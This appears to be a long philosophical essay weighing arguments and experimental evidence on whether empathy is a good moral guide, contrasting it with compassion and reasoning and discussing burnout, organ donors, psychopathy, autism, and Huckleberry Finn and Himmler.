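Some of empathy's unevenness comes from people's choices. Zaki has argued that people seek or avoid empathy according to their goals. They avoid it when they expect it to hurt, cost them money or weaken them in a competition, and seek it when they want closeness or approval. A man who crosses the road before he reaches a beggar has controlled his empathy, even if he later says he felt nothing.

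Daryl Cameron and colleagues measured this avoidance in *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019). Participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards. With one deck, they had to share the feelings of a person in a photograph, such as a child refugee; with the other, they only had to describe the person's appearance. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people tended to avoid the empathy deck and rated it as more effortful and more unpleasant. When the researchers led participants to believe they were good at empathising, the avoidance disappeared. The studies all came from one research team and used one kind of task.

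The finding weakens the claim that people cannot extend their empathy, since some of them were simply choosing not to. But it also supports critics of empathy. If people avoid empathy because it is hard, they will probably avoid it most with those for whom it is hardest to feel, such as distant strangers and people they dislike. If they rely on empathy for moral guidance only when they feel up to it, they will overlook many victims, even if nothing in human nature forces them to.

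Empathy for one person can also improve attitudes towards others in the same group. In *Empathy and Attitudes*, Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997) led participants to feel empathy for a young woman with AIDS and, in a second experiment, for a homeless man. The participants' attitudes towards people with AIDS and homeless people in general improved. Prinz doubts that attention to one person can lead to wider help, and cites the waiting list as evidence. The difference may be that Sheri was competing with other sick children for the drug, while the woman with AIDS had no competitors. Empathy for one member of a group may help the whole group when a campaigner wants donations or better laws, but harm the other members when someone has to decide who gets help first.

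### Correcting empathy by reflection

Persson and Savulescu accept nearly everything the critics say about spontaneous empathy, but they argue that people can partly control their empathy, because they define it differently. On their account, a woman who sees a man hit his thumb with a hammer imagines feeling physical pain but does not actually feel it, and she has some control over what she imagines. If she notices that she has ignored someone because he is dirty or deformed, she can recognise that his appearance does not make his suffering matter less, and deliberately imagine what he is going through.

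They compare this to prudence. A smoker can easily imagine a pain he expects this afternoon but struggles to imagine lung cancer in thirty years. His concern for himself is biased towards the near future, but nobody would advise him to stop imagining his future. He should picture the cancer more vividly until it affects what he does today. They concede that neither he nor the empathiser will remove the bias completely. They think imperfectly corrected empathy is still better than none, because without empathy people might not care about anyone's suffering.

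The analogy is persuasive about motivation but less so about fairness. The smoker has one future, and whatever makes him care about it more will usually help. A doctor with forty patients has to compare their claims, and if she deliberately imagines the suffering of one neglected patient, she may simply shift her bias to that patient. Persson and Savulescu suggest imagining one arbitrary member of a group and reminding oneself that every other member's suffering is equally real. But then the doctor relies mostly on the reminder to compare her patients' claims, and on empathy for the motive to act. The experiments with instructions also suggest that briefly trying to imagine someone's feelings adds little to what people already feel. Persson and Savulescu would reply that the effort has to be persistent.

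Bloom is closer to Persson and Savulescu than his title suggests. He says that if he could genetically design a child, he would be wary of removing its empathy, but would make sure that rational deliberation could shape, direct and override it. Persson and Savulescu observe that this is what they mean by reflective empathy. They and Bloom still disagree about how far actual people can control their empathy in this way.

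Kauppinen gives a fuller account of how people might correct empathy's bias. He agrees that immediate empathy is a poor guide but argues that people correct it much as Hume and Smith described, by taking an impartial point of view. He thinks they have a practical motive to do this, because they would constantly quarrel about who deserved what if everyone blamed and praised according to personal attachments.

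He does not expect anyone to do this for millions of people. People take up the impartial view in small, typical cases, such as one person cheating another, then form general rules and apply them to cases too large or too distant for feeling. This answers Prinz's complaint that nobody could feel for everyone in need. It also fits the surgeon from the first section, who does not need to feel equally for every patient on her list because the hospital made its rules before she met any of them.

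Kauppinen's evidence is harder to assess. Eran Halperin and colleagues showed Israelis a presentation designed to make them angry at Palestinians. They asked some viewers to respond like scientists, in a cold and detached way. These viewers reported less anger and more support for conciliatory policies than the others. The researchers repeated the study around the time of the Palestinian bid for United Nations membership and found a similar effect, which was still present five months later.

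Kauppinen takes this to mean that people can regulate their empathy by reference to an ideal. He admits that detachment is not the same as impartial sympathy, and that the researchers did not ask participants for moral judgments. But Prinz recommends cold detachment when he says people should decide about aid with "empathetic blinders on". The Israeli viewers apparently became more conciliatory by feeling less for their own side, and Kauppinen thinks it unlikely that they came to feel more for the Palestinians. The study therefore supports the critics of empathy at least as well as it supports him.

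Smith's explanation of the motive has a similar weakness. Neighbours and colleagues can complain when someone judges them unfairly, which gives that person a reason to correct the bias. Villagers on another continent cannot complain to him, so the pressure to correct the bias is weakest for distant people, where the bias is worst. Smith saw this difficulty, since he wrote that moral sentiments are most easily corrupted when the partial spectator is at hand and the impartial one is far away.

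### Empathy as a trainable virtue

Peterson thinks the whole argument depends on treating empathy as a fixed trait. Prinz says that people can no more overcome its limits than cross an ocean by bicycle, and Bloom has called it "bred in the bone". Peterson argues that if people could improve their empathic reactions, there would be no reason to oppose empathy. He proposes treating empathy as a virtue, which people learn over time and exercise with judgment. An untrained person who wants to be brave may run into danger for no good reason, but that doesn't mean people should avoid courage.

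Bloom and Prinz can admit that training improves empathy and still argue against relying on it, as long as some other guide remains more accurate or takes less effort to use well. Similarly, a person can get better at estimating distances by eye and still do better with a tape measure.

Peterson's evidence for training is also mixed. He cites a 2013 experiment by David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano, in which people who had read literary fiction became better at identifying emotions from photographs of eyes. Later teams with larger samples failed to reproduce this. The test also measured cognitive empathy, and someone may read faces more accurately without becoming any fairer. A study of children reading Harry Potter is more relevant because it found that their attitudes towards stigmatised groups changed. Studies of doctors show that empathy can change, but not always for the better. Doctors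 who watched needles going into hands and feet did not show the brain response that other people did, and medical students' empathy declined during their training. But one team found that training doctors in empathy improved their patients' ratings of them.

People who are unusually generous to strangers provide another kind of test. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 65 people who had donated organs to strangers, 119 effective altruists (who try to do as much good as possible with their donations) and 176 members of the general population. Compared with the general population, the organ donors tended to be more empathic and the effective altruists tended to be better at reasoning. Both groups also had a higher opinion of people who chose to do more good for distant strangers instead of helping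 someone close to them.

In the study, people with more empathy and people with stronger reasoning were each more willing to help impartially and effectively, and those who had both were often the most willing. If empathy necessarily made people parochial, the most empathic participants should have been among the least impartial. The study is correlational, so it cannot establish that empathy made the donors generous, and people who give a kidney to a stranger are not typical. But the results are hard to reconcile with Prinz's claim that empathy is useful only for helping people close to us.

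### Reasoning, anger and guilt as alternatives

If people can only partly correct their empathy, whether they should stop relying on it depends on what they would use instead. Passos-Ferreira agrees that empathy distorts judgment but argues that this is no reason to avoid it, because fear, shame, admiration and outrage distort judgment too. She points out that outrage has led to lynchings. She also thinks empathy helps people understand things they would otherwise miss, as when doctors and parents in an intensive care unit try to imagine what life is like for a baby who cannot tell them.

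Reasoning can be biased too. Kauppinen describes a rich man who brushes past a polite beggar and later explains that charity discourages self-reliance. He may be right about charity, but the argument also serves his own interest. Kauppinen also observes that people on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict explain away the other side's suffering by saying that they brought it on themselves. In both cases, people use reasoning to justify the partiality they started with. But reasoning is easier to check, because people can write an argument down and show it to someone with different interests. A hospital can publish the rules for its waiting list, but nobody can check whether a surgeon felt the right amount of empathy for each patient.

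Prinz cannot rely on reasoning alone, because he thinks moral judgments consist of emotions. He concedes that people also feel anger and guilt more readily about things near them, but he argues that empathy is worse because its bias is intrinsic. Empathy links two individuals, and its function is arguably to align the feelings of people in close relationships. Anger and guilt are properly directed at kinds of action, such as theft, torture or genocide, so people can feel them even when nobody could picture the victims. He adds that people who are not outraged by mass rape abroad may have relied too much on empathy.

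Empathy links two individuals, which explains why it handles large numbers badly but not why it should favor people who are nearby or familiar. The organ donors felt for people they had never met, and a nurse on a night shift may feel for each stranger she treats. To get from the point that empathy works one person at a time to the conclusion that it reaches only those close to us, Prinz needs the claim that it evolved to bind families and friends. Even if it did, people may have learned to use it more widely, just as they play the piano with hands that evolved for gripping.

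Prinz's own theory of guilt makes it harder for him to deny that empathy can extend to strangers. According to Passos-Ferreira, he holds that guilt is sadness that people have learned to feel when they harm someone they care about. Guilt, like empathy, therefore starts with those a person is close to. But Prinz thinks experience can attach an emotion to new objects, which is how someone comes to feel guilty about damage to the environment. He gives no good reason why empathy could not extend to strangers in the same way.

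Anger depends on what people take the action to be. Onlookers may call it a crime when another country's soldiers demolish a family's house but a security measure when their own soldiers do it, and then they no longer see the action that was supposed to make them angry. Persson and Savulescu add that parents can teach children to be outraged by nearly anything, including working on Sundays or consensual sex between men. They argue that one can't explain why torture is wrong and those acts are not without mentioning that torture harms somebody. Prinz wants people to avoid thinking about particular victims because he fears bias, but someone who never thinks about victims will find it hard to tell which of the outrages he was taught he should keep.

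Prinz could answer that he only needs to know that torture causes harm, without feeling any of it. That knowledge would be enough to correct a list of forbidden actions, but it would not help with suffering no one caused, such as a congenital disability or Smith's earthquake, where there is nobody to be angry with and usually nothing to feel guilty about. There, Prinz can appeal to the pleasure of giving or to concern for the victims. But concern seems open to the same bias as empathy, since it is roughly what Batson's participants reported when they moved Sheri ahead of sicker children.

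## Whether compassion without shared feeling does better

Bloom calls his alternative to empathy rational compassion. A person who has it cares about other people's welfare and decides how to improve it by reasoning about the drawbacks and effects of each act. In a 2016 talk at the Carnegie Council, he agreed with Hume that reasoning isn't enough and people need an emotional push to do good, but argued that guilt, shame, concern for reputation and an honest wish for a better world can supply it as well as empathy can. He favours compassion as the motive.

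In an essay excerpted in The Dish's *We Shouldn't Feel Each Other's Pain?* (2014), Bloom imagines that a close friend's child has drowned. An empathic person would feel as much of the friend's grief as possible, while a compassionate person would love her and want to help without having to mirror her anguish. Similarly, a donor can send money to starving children without imagining what it is like to starve to death.

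Bloom's example of this reasoning is a Western tourist who meets a child begging in India. Giving her money is almost irresistible, but Bloom says it supports criminal organisations that enslave and often maim children, so the tourist should help in some other way. When he made this point on a radio programme, a pastor replied that she loved giving to beggars because of the intimacy it created. He later decided that the right answer depends on whether she wants to feel good or to improve the world. But a tourist could also give the money out of compassion, without sharing the child's hunger. The information about the gangs should change the tourist's mind, and someone who does share the child's misery can use that information too.

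Bloom therefore has to claim that concern can motivate people who do not share the sufferer's feelings, and that it is less biased than empathy, or at least easier to correct. This goes further than saying that people should think before they give.

The most direct evidence on motivation comes from *Are Empathy and Concern Psychologically Distinct?*, in which Bloom and two of his graduate students, Matthew Jordan and Dorsa Amir, devised a questionnaire for emotional empathy and compared it with a measure of concern. The answers separated statistically into two traits. People with more concern acted more generously, while empathy was either unrelated to generosity or went with less of it. This supports Bloom, but the participants presumably all had some capacity for both, so the study does not establish whether concern would move someone who had never shared a feeling.

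### Training in empathy and in compassion

While writing his book, Bloom met the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard at a conference and told him, with some embarrassment, that he was arguing against empathy. Ricard replied that this was too obvious to write about. He had been working with the neuroscientist Tania Singer, whose group trained people in empathy and in compassion and compared the results.

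The group's first study, *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training* (Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues, 2013), followed 28 women who took a six-hour course in loving-kindness meditation and 30 who learned a memory technique. The meditators pictured someone they loved, then extended that warmth to themselves, a neutral person, a person in difficulty, and finally strangers and humanity in general. Both groups also practised at home or in evening classes. Before and after training, the women watched silent clips from news footage and documentaries in a scanner. Half the clips showed people in distress and half showed everyday activities. The women rated how much empathy, positive feeling and negative feeling each clip produced.

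After compassion training, the women reported more positive feeling, even when they watched people suffer. The researchers had expected negative feeling to fall, but the women apparently felt about as bad as before. They also reported more empathy for the people in the everyday clips. The study therefore does not show compassion replacing shared feeling.

The scans were consistent with the reports of warmth. While watching distressing clips, the compassion group showed more activity than the memory group in regions such as the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the putamen, which earlier studies had linked to reward and affection. These regions are also active in many other states, so the scans alone could not establish that the women felt compassion.

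*Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (Klimecki et al., 2014), a second study by the same group, compared the two kinds of training. Women first trained to share other people's suffering. They then reported more negative feeling when they watched the clips, and showed more activity in the anterior insula and anterior midcingulate cortex, regions associated with empathy for pain. When the same women then trained in compassion, the increase in negative feeling reversed, positive feeling rose, and activity increased in a separate network that included the ventral striatum. A control group that took memory courses did not show the increase in negative feeling.

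Bloom concludes from this research that empathy exhausts people, while compassion invigorates them and makes them better helpers. The second study supports the claim about feelings, with some reservations. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* reports that the study compared only 25 women with 28 controls and did not assign them to groups at random. Women who practised more did not show larger effects. All 25 women had also just spent a day practising resonance when they began compassion training, so the effect of the reverse order is unknown, and the experiment could not test whether compassion works without prior resonance.

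The participants also had no way to relieve the suffering they watched. A nurse who feels a patient's pain can often relieve it, which may then ease her own distress. Practising empathy with strangers on a screen leaves out this chance to help, so it may make empathy look more exhausting than it is.

Other experiments measured helping. Klimecki (2015) describes an experiment by Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer in which people played a computer game that let them help another player, before and after a few days of compassion training. The training increased helping. Weng and colleagues (2013) compared two weeks of compassion training with training in reappraisal, in which people learned to reinterpret stressful events to feel less upset. Participants then saw one player treat another unfairly and could spend their own money to make up the victim's loss. Those trained in compassion spent more.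 This is evidence for Bloom, because it suggests that compassion does more than calm the helper.

Training probably has modest effects on attitudes. In *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, a randomised trial of training by phone app, compassion for others rose by a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. The researchers noted that earlier results on compassion for others had been inconsistent.

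### Burnout in doctors and nurses

Bloom argues that doctors who feel their patients' suffering burn out, and that their patients don't benefit either. When he accompanied an uncle with cancer to appointments, the doctors his uncle liked were confident, clear and honest, and did not mirror his anxiety. But Diane Rosenstein, a former director of social work at a city hospital, told Bloom that in her experience the young doctors who felt least connected to their patients liked their jobs less and burned out, while those who still enjoyed listening kept practising into their sixties and seventies. Bloom agreed about listening, and mentioned a psychologist friend who finds her patients' stories invigorating, but he maintained that connecting with a patient does not require feeling the patient's pain.

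In *Empathy in Clinical Practice* (2013), Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and Jean Decety surveyed 7,584 practising doctors. Those prone to personal distress reported more compassion fatigue, which combines burnout with the stress of exposure to other people's trauma. Those with more empathic concern reported more satisfaction from their work. In 2016, Joana Duarte and colleagues found the same link between concern and satisfaction among 280 Portuguese nurses. But nurses who scored high on the emotional side of empathy, which included both concern and distress, also reported more fatigue.

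Neither survey shows what causes what, since exhaustion may itself make doctors easily distressed or stop them caring about their patients. The questionnaire used in both surveys also has separate scales for concern and personal distress, but none for feeling what another person feels. The results are therefore evidence against being overwhelmed, but not against sharing a patient's feelings. A doctor who briefly shares a patient's fear and then turns back to the patient might do as well as one who never shares it, but the surveys didn't measure this difference.

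### Kidney donors and effective altruists

If concern motivates people without shared feeling, some of the most generous people should respond no more strongly than others to a stranger's pain. In a 2014 study, the psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues tested 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, which involves surgery and offers no material reward. The donors recognised fearful faces better than a comparison group did, and their amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to fear, reacted more strongly to those faces.

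In 2018, Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Marsh and others compared 25 donors with 27 similar people who had not donated. Participants felt pain and watched a stranger feel it. Activity in the anterior insula during the two experiences overlapped more in the donors. Singer's group increased this same response by training people in empathy, and here it occurred in people who are clearly generous.

The finding does not show that the donors gave because they felt strangers' pain. The researchers scanned them after they had donated, and the donors might have the same brain response without being aware of any shared feeling. But strong resonance did not prevent them from making a considerable sacrifice to help strangers.

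Bloom thinks people can help others without empathy, and his best examples are effective altruists, who help people they have never seen and animals that nobody finds adorable. In 2026 he told Social Science Bites that people he respects still tell him empathy is the "only game in town", because without it nobody would do anything for anyone. He thinks this is too pessimistic about human nature. The comparison by Law and colleagues in the previous section partly supports him, since effective altruists stood out from the general population for their reasoning, and organ donors for their empathy. But an effective altruist with ordinary empathy still has empathy, and may have needed it to start caring about strangers. The comparison suggests that people can come to help strangers by more than one route, but it doesn't show which route would work for most people.

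Bloom admits that effective altruists are few and unpopular. He mentions research by his colleague George Newman in which people preferred a man who did nothing for others to one who helped them in a calculating, maximising way. Such attitudes will make rational compassion harder to spread, though they don't make it wrong.

### Whether compassion is less biased

The evidence for compassion so far mostly concerns how helpers feel and how much they help. Bloom's argument also requires compassion to be fairer than empathy, since unfairness was his main complaint about empathy. Batson's waiting-list experiment gives reason to doubt that it is, because the participants who favoured Sheri reported feeling compassionate towards her.

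Elizabeth Simas, Scott Clifford and Justin Kirkland found a similar problem in *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization* (2020). In a national survey, Americans with more empathic concern were more polarised in their feelings about the two parties. In an experiment, students high in concern also showed more partisan bias when judging a report of a protest against a controversial campus speaker. Concern for people in general, as the questionnaire measures it, did not lead people to treat opposing sides more evenly.

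The survey result has an innocent explanation. A woman who cares about poor families may dislike the party she thinks makes them poorer, and her dislike may be justified if she is right about its policies. The experiment is harder to explain this way, because the concerned students' judgments of similar events depended more on which side was involved. But it relied on people's own reports of how caring they are, and some may have meant that they care about their own side.

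Persson and Savulescu argue that compassion has the same faults as empathy. People feel more of it for suffering that is close in time, for those who have been friendly to them, and for a single known person than for an anonymous mass. Bloom disagrees about the last point, because it is normal to say that one feels compassion for millions of malaria victims but weird to say that one has empathy for them. This usage shows that people can feel compassion for a large group, but a person can feel compassion for millions and still do more for the one whose photograph she has seen.

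Bloom could reply that he never proposed relying on compassion alone, and that reasoning will correct its bias. But reflection can correct some of empathy's bias too, as his critics say, so he needs evidence that it corrects compassion's more easily. The loving-kindness courses are promising because they train people to extend to strangers the warmth they feel for someone they love. Researchers could test this by repeating the waiting-list experiment with people who had taken such a course. If they still moved Sheri ahead of sicker children, the training would have made them warmer but no fairer. The experiments by Singer's group and by Weng and colleagues did not pose that choice, because no one else had a stronger claim to help than the person in need.

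### Whether the two come as a package

Some of Bloom's critics think compassion requires empathy. In his talk, he described two versions of this objection that he had heard in discussions with doctors and therapists. Some say they need to feel a little of what a patient feels in order to help, though they must not become immersed in it. Others say they no longer need this shared feeling but could never have become compassionate without it.

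Marlin Mattson, a psychiatrist in the audience at Bloom's talk, said that in fifty years of practice he had found that empathy leads to compassion and to the ability to listen. He added that he and his students "don't necessarily actually feel the pain" but put themselves in the patient's situation and begin to understand it. Bloom does not object to that kind of understanding. In "Understanding Does Not Require Feeling", his final response to critics in the Boston Review, he wrote that the conclusion that compassion and empathy come as a package is "almost surely mistaken". In the talk, he said that people who think a doctor needs a taste of the patient's experience are confusing understanding another person with having the experience oneself.

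Understanding may tell a doctor what is wrong with her patient, but it does not explain why she should care, since a con man may understand his victim perfectly. Persson and Savulescu ask what must be added to understanding to produce concern, and they propose imagination. Being in pain makes people want to stop it, so vividly imagining another's pain could make them want to stop that too, though less strongly. Bloom observes that people who console a victim look concerned, not anguished. Persson and Savulescu reply that this is to be expected if the consolers only imagine the anguish, because an imagined feeling need not show on the face.

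Their proposal has trouble with cases where there is nothing similar to imagine. They accept that someone born unable to feel physical pain cannot empathise with people who are in it. But a woman with this condition might be very worried when her son breaks his arm, and take him straight to hospital. They could reply that she imagines his fear, having felt fear herself, but this would not explain concern for Batson's unconscious accident victim, who has no feelings to imagine.

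The remaining claim is that compassion develops out of empathy. The linguist George Lakoff argued a version of this in an exchange with the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy, saying that concern for people beyond our reach is "extended empathy", which grows out of the direct kind. Bloom, who studies young children, replies to claims like this that one- to three-year-olds show plenty of kindness and concern, while emotional empathy develops fairly late and unreliably. He suggests that compassion may come first, or that the two are independent.

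Part of this disagreement is about what counts as empathy. Bloom can discount the contagious crying of newborns, which begins long before they comfort anyone, but concern could still develop from it. Observing which behaviour appears first won't show whether it does, since one ability can precede another without producing it. If Bloom is wrong about development, parents would have reason to encourage empathy in small children even if adults should rely on it less.

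In 2026 Bloom also accepted that compassion and understanding are sometimes not enough for the person receiving them. When his wife is furious with somebody, she wants him to be angry too, rather than to tell her that he loves her or understands why she is angry.

He said the book had been partly an exercise in self-help. He describes himself as too empathic, and says he will do a lot for a friend or a student but finds it hard to motivate himself to help people starving on the other side of the world. He believes he should be fairer, and says his emotions keep him from it. This suggests that accepting the argument for rational compassion may not be enough to motivate a person to act on it.

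## Whether moral judgment can do without empathy

Bloom's judgment that he should do more for distant strangers goes against his feelings, and Prinz thinks that people can make moral judgments without empathy. Hume made sympathy a precondition of moral approval, and Prinz distinguishes six things this could mean. Empathy could be part of a moral judgment, cause it, or give children the ability to make such judgments. It could also reveal the facts that a judgment depends on, justify the judgment, or move people to act on it. Prinz rejects all six, though some of his counterexamples are stronger than others.

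### Prinz's counterexamples

If approval consisted of empathy, a person who approves of an act would share the feelings of someone involved in it. But when a man gives money to a neighbour in need, she feels grateful and he feels kindly towards her or perhaps sorry for her, while an onlooker who approves feels admiration. The mismatch is plainer with wrongdoing, since people who see a pickpocket at work get angry while his victim, who has noticed nothing, feels fine. For Slote, approval consists of empathy with the person who acts, and Camassa quotes him describing disapproval as being "chilled" by someone's cold-heartedness. Prinz points out, however, that a recovering paedophile may empathise with another offender and still condemn him harshly, so a failure to empathise cannot explain the condemnation.

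People can make moral judgments without empathy causing them. A woman whose bicycle has been stolen is outraged without empathising, since she is the victim herself. People also condemn tax evasion, though its victims are hard to picture, and they can call Nero a despot without thinking of anyone he harmed. Prinz holds that anger is directed at kinds of action, so he thinks recognising an act as theft is enough to provoke it. He also cites consensual incest between adult siblings, which many participants in a study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues condemned without consistently pointing to anyone who suffered. These participants judged without empathy, but a reader who thinks they were merely disgusted may wish they had asked whether anyone was hurt.

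None of this explains how people came to be angry about theft in the first place, and on this question Prinz's critics have better arguments. Prinz thinks punishment and imitation are enough to explain it. When parents punish a child for hitting other children by shouting at her, sending her to her room or taking away a treat, she feels afraid, ashamed or sad, and she comes to associate those feelings with hitting. She also copies her parents' outrage. Prinz observes that attention often shifts away from the child she hit as soon as the punishment begins.

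Camassa doubts that a child without empathy would learn what was wrong with hitting. He takes up Prinz's example of a man who eats the last cookie in a packet he has been sharing with a friend. The man can feel guilty even if he sees that his friend is delighted, because he considers the act greedy. Camassa replies that the man needed empathy to learn what greed is, since greedy people disregard what others want. Parents teach this by asking a child how he would feel if his sister did the same to him, a method Hoffman calls induction. Without it, Camassa thinks, the rule about cookies would have remained a convention that adults imposed. He relies partly on memories of his own childhood, and he admits that the research does not settle the matter. A child might also answer his parents' question by imagining his sister's feelings without sharing them.

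Prinz's account of moral learning makes it harder for him to leave empathy out. He says that a child who hits another child and sees that it hurt will feel bad through emotional contagion. Passos-Ferreira argues that contagion alone gives the child only her own distress, and that she needs empathy to recognise that distress as a response to the other child's pain.

Prinz also claims that empathy enters moral reasoning too late to be its source. Borg (2014), in *From ape empathy to human morality?*, re-examines the study Prinz cites, in which Nancy Eisenberg-Berg gave 125 schoolchildren four moral dilemmas. In one, a village with just enough food for itself had to decide whether to feed a neighbouring village that had lost its crops to a flood. Older pupils gave more clearly empathic reasons than younger ones. Borg objects that the story asks small children to take the position of a whole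 village and feel for anonymous strangers, which is much harder than feeling for a crying playmate. Even second-graders often said they would help because someone was hungry, which Eisenberg-Berg counted as a primitive form of empathy.

It may have been compassion instead, since a child can notice someone's hunger and want to relieve it without feeling anything like hunger herself. This doesn't refute Borg, who claims only that children might learn prohibitions through rules and punishment but need empathy to learn to help, and that nobody has ruled this out.

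Prinz's argument is stronger when it concerns justification. A burglary is wrong because of the harm it does to the householder, and an onlooker's empathy does not make it any worse. Asking someone to imagine coming home to a ransacked house draws his attention to that harm, but his imagining it is not what makes the burglary wrong. A defender of empathy can accept this and still value empathy for helping people notice harm.

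Prinz gives examples of people whose moral convictions motivate them to act without empathy. Activists may feel proud of their cause, and members of a majority may support a minority out of guilt. He also mentions conservatives who campaigned against gay marriage out of disgust, with no empathy for the couples. This last example proves his point about motivation but makes doing without empathy less appealing, because many readers will think the campaigners should have felt some.

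*Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) argues that Prinz sets too low a standard for moral competence. A robot's makers could give it moral principles, so that it judges correctly and acts on its judgments, but to the robot these principles would be just another program. The paper concludes that a morally competent being must also care about others and feel bound by their demands. It adds that a mechanism can be necessary even if it works imperfectly, so empathy's biases do not prove that people could do without it. Both points are sound, but neither shows that the robot needs empathy in Prinz's sense. Compassion might supply what is missing, and the paper reaches its conclusion partly by defining empathy more broadly than Prinz does.

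### Psychopathy and autism

Real people who have little empathy would be a better test than an imaginary robot. Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* describes psychopathy as a personality disorder that combines antisocial behaviour with shallow emotions, lack of empathy and an inability to feel guilt. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked psychopathic offenders about moral and conventional wrongs. Most people, including small children, think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. The psychopathic offenders did not draw this distinction clearly, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair concluded that children normally learn that violence is wrong by finding other people's distress unpleasant, and that psychopaths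 do not learn this.

Prinz replies that psychopaths also feel unusually little fear and sadness, so punishment teaches them little, and this would explain their moral failure without appeal to empathy. Passos-Ferreira accepts that they feel little fear but adds that a person who barely feels fear cannot share anyone else's. The emotional deficit may therefore cause the moral failure by limiting empathy. Studying psychopaths alone cannot decide between these explanations, because the deficits occur together. Borg observes that a group that lacked empathy but understood morality perfectly well would show that moral understanding does not require empathy.

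The philosopher Jeanette Kennett thinks autistic people come close to being a group that makes moral judgments without empathy. Many of them have difficulty working out what others think and feel, yet they do not share the psychopath's amoralism. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett argues that their moral thinking supports Kant over Hume. She says an autistic person who cannot intuit what a colleague needs may still want to do what is right, and may work out rules and follow them conscientiously, if sometimes clumsily. On this view, the psychopath lacks respect for reasons. He often reads people well enough to deceive them but doesn't take their interests as reasons.

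Followers of Hume reply that Kennett conflates two kinds of empathy. Autistic people's difficulty is mainly with cognitive empathy, whereas Hume's theory depends on feeling. Blair found that autistic children responded to pictures of people in distress much as other children did. If so, autistic people have the feeling and psychopaths lack it, as Hume would predict. Prinz disputes this interpretation. He cites a study in which autistic participants scored lower than others on six measures of empathy but high on personal distress, so Blair's children may simply have found the pictures upsetting.

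The evidence on autistic people's concern for others is also mixed. Passos-Ferreira describes research by Peter Hobson and colleagues in which parents said their autistic children were jealous and picked up other people's moods, but less often showed concern or guilt. However, a child may feel concern without showing it in a way parents notice. The sociologist Damian Milton has argued that some of the supposed deficit is mutual, because non-autistic people are also poor at understanding autistic people. In a 2010 brain-imaging study, Geoffrey Bird, Tania Singer and colleagues found that weak responses to another person's pain were associated with difficulty identifying one's own feelings, which is common in autism but separate from it, and not with autism itself.

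This weakens Kennett's argument, because many of the conscientious people she relies on probably do feel for others, but it doesn't vindicate empathy. The philosopher Victoria McGeer agrees with Hume that all moral agency depends on emotion, but thinks concern can provide that emotion where empathy is lacking. Her view fits the contrast between the two groups at least as well as the claim that people must share one another's feelings does.

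Later research also casts doubt on the assumption that psychopaths judge badly. In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser presented psychopathic offenders with dilemmas such as whether to push one man to his death to save five others. The psychopathic offenders answered much as other offenders and people without criminal records did. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl suspected that the men in Blair's study had condemned everything to make a good impression. In a 2012 study, they told prisoners that society considered exactly half the acts on a list wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which ones. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well prisoners did, although higher scores for emotional shallowness went with slightly worse results. When Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the available studies, they found that psychopathy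 was only weakly related to abnormal moral judgment.

Prinz can cite these results as evidence that moral judgment doesn't require empathy, but they also threaten his own theory. He thinks moral judgments consist of emotions such as anger and guilt, and psychopaths feel less of those too. He could answer that psychopaths only report what other people call wrong, as a tourist might report which foods a religion forbids. The 2012 study is open to this reading because it asked prisoners about society's view. But if he reads it that way, he can't use it to show that people make genuine moral judgments without empathy. The studies do suggest that knowing which acts count as wrong is much less demanding than caring that they are wrong.

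### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

A person can also care a great deal about doing right and have terrible principles. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, uses Mark Twain's novel to ask what sympathy can do for such a person. Huck, a boy from a slave state, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the free state of Illinois, Jim says he will soon be free and owes it all to Huck. Huck's conscience torments him for helping to steal Miss Watson's property, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. He returns to the raft convinced he has done wrong.

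Heinrich Himmler had the opposite conflict, and he acted on his principles, which Huck was too weak to do. In 1943 he told SS generals that they had seen heaps of corpses and, apart from some cases of human weakness, had stayed decent, and that this had made them hard. He regarded the horror they felt as a temptation to neglect their duty. His masseur, Felix Kersten, described Himmler's stomach convulsions, which Bennett attributes to the sympathies Himmler had overridden.

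A rule of always overriding feeling makes people exactly as good as their principles, and Huck would have handed Jim over if he had followed it. Bloom would say he recommends overriding empathy with *good* reasoning, and that neither Huck nor Himmler reasoned well. That is true, but people with bad principles rarely know it, so they cannot follow advice to trust only sound principles. They need some independent sign that something is wrong, and feeling sick about what they are about to do may be the only one they get.

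Bennett recommends checking principles against sympathies, so that someone who sees what a principle leads to may find he can no longer hold it. But he does not conclude that sympathy should always win. He also values principles because they protect others when a person is depressed, angry or self-absorbed. After the episode with the slave hunters, Huck decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest, which works only as long as his sympathies are kind. Sympathy can also mislead even the kindest people. A mother whose sick child screams and clings to her may feel like keeping the doctor away, but she should let the doctor examine the child.

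Huck's behaviour isn't clearly a case of emotional empathy. Bennett uses "sympathy" for every sort of fellow-feeling, including pity and reluctance to bring misfortune on someone. When Jim, overjoyed, calls Huck his best friend, Huck feels sick rather than sharing his joy. Affection and compassion explain Huck's behaviour better, so Bloom could side with him against Himmler and still oppose shared feeling. But the episode counts against the view that reasoning should overrule compassion whenever the two conflict.

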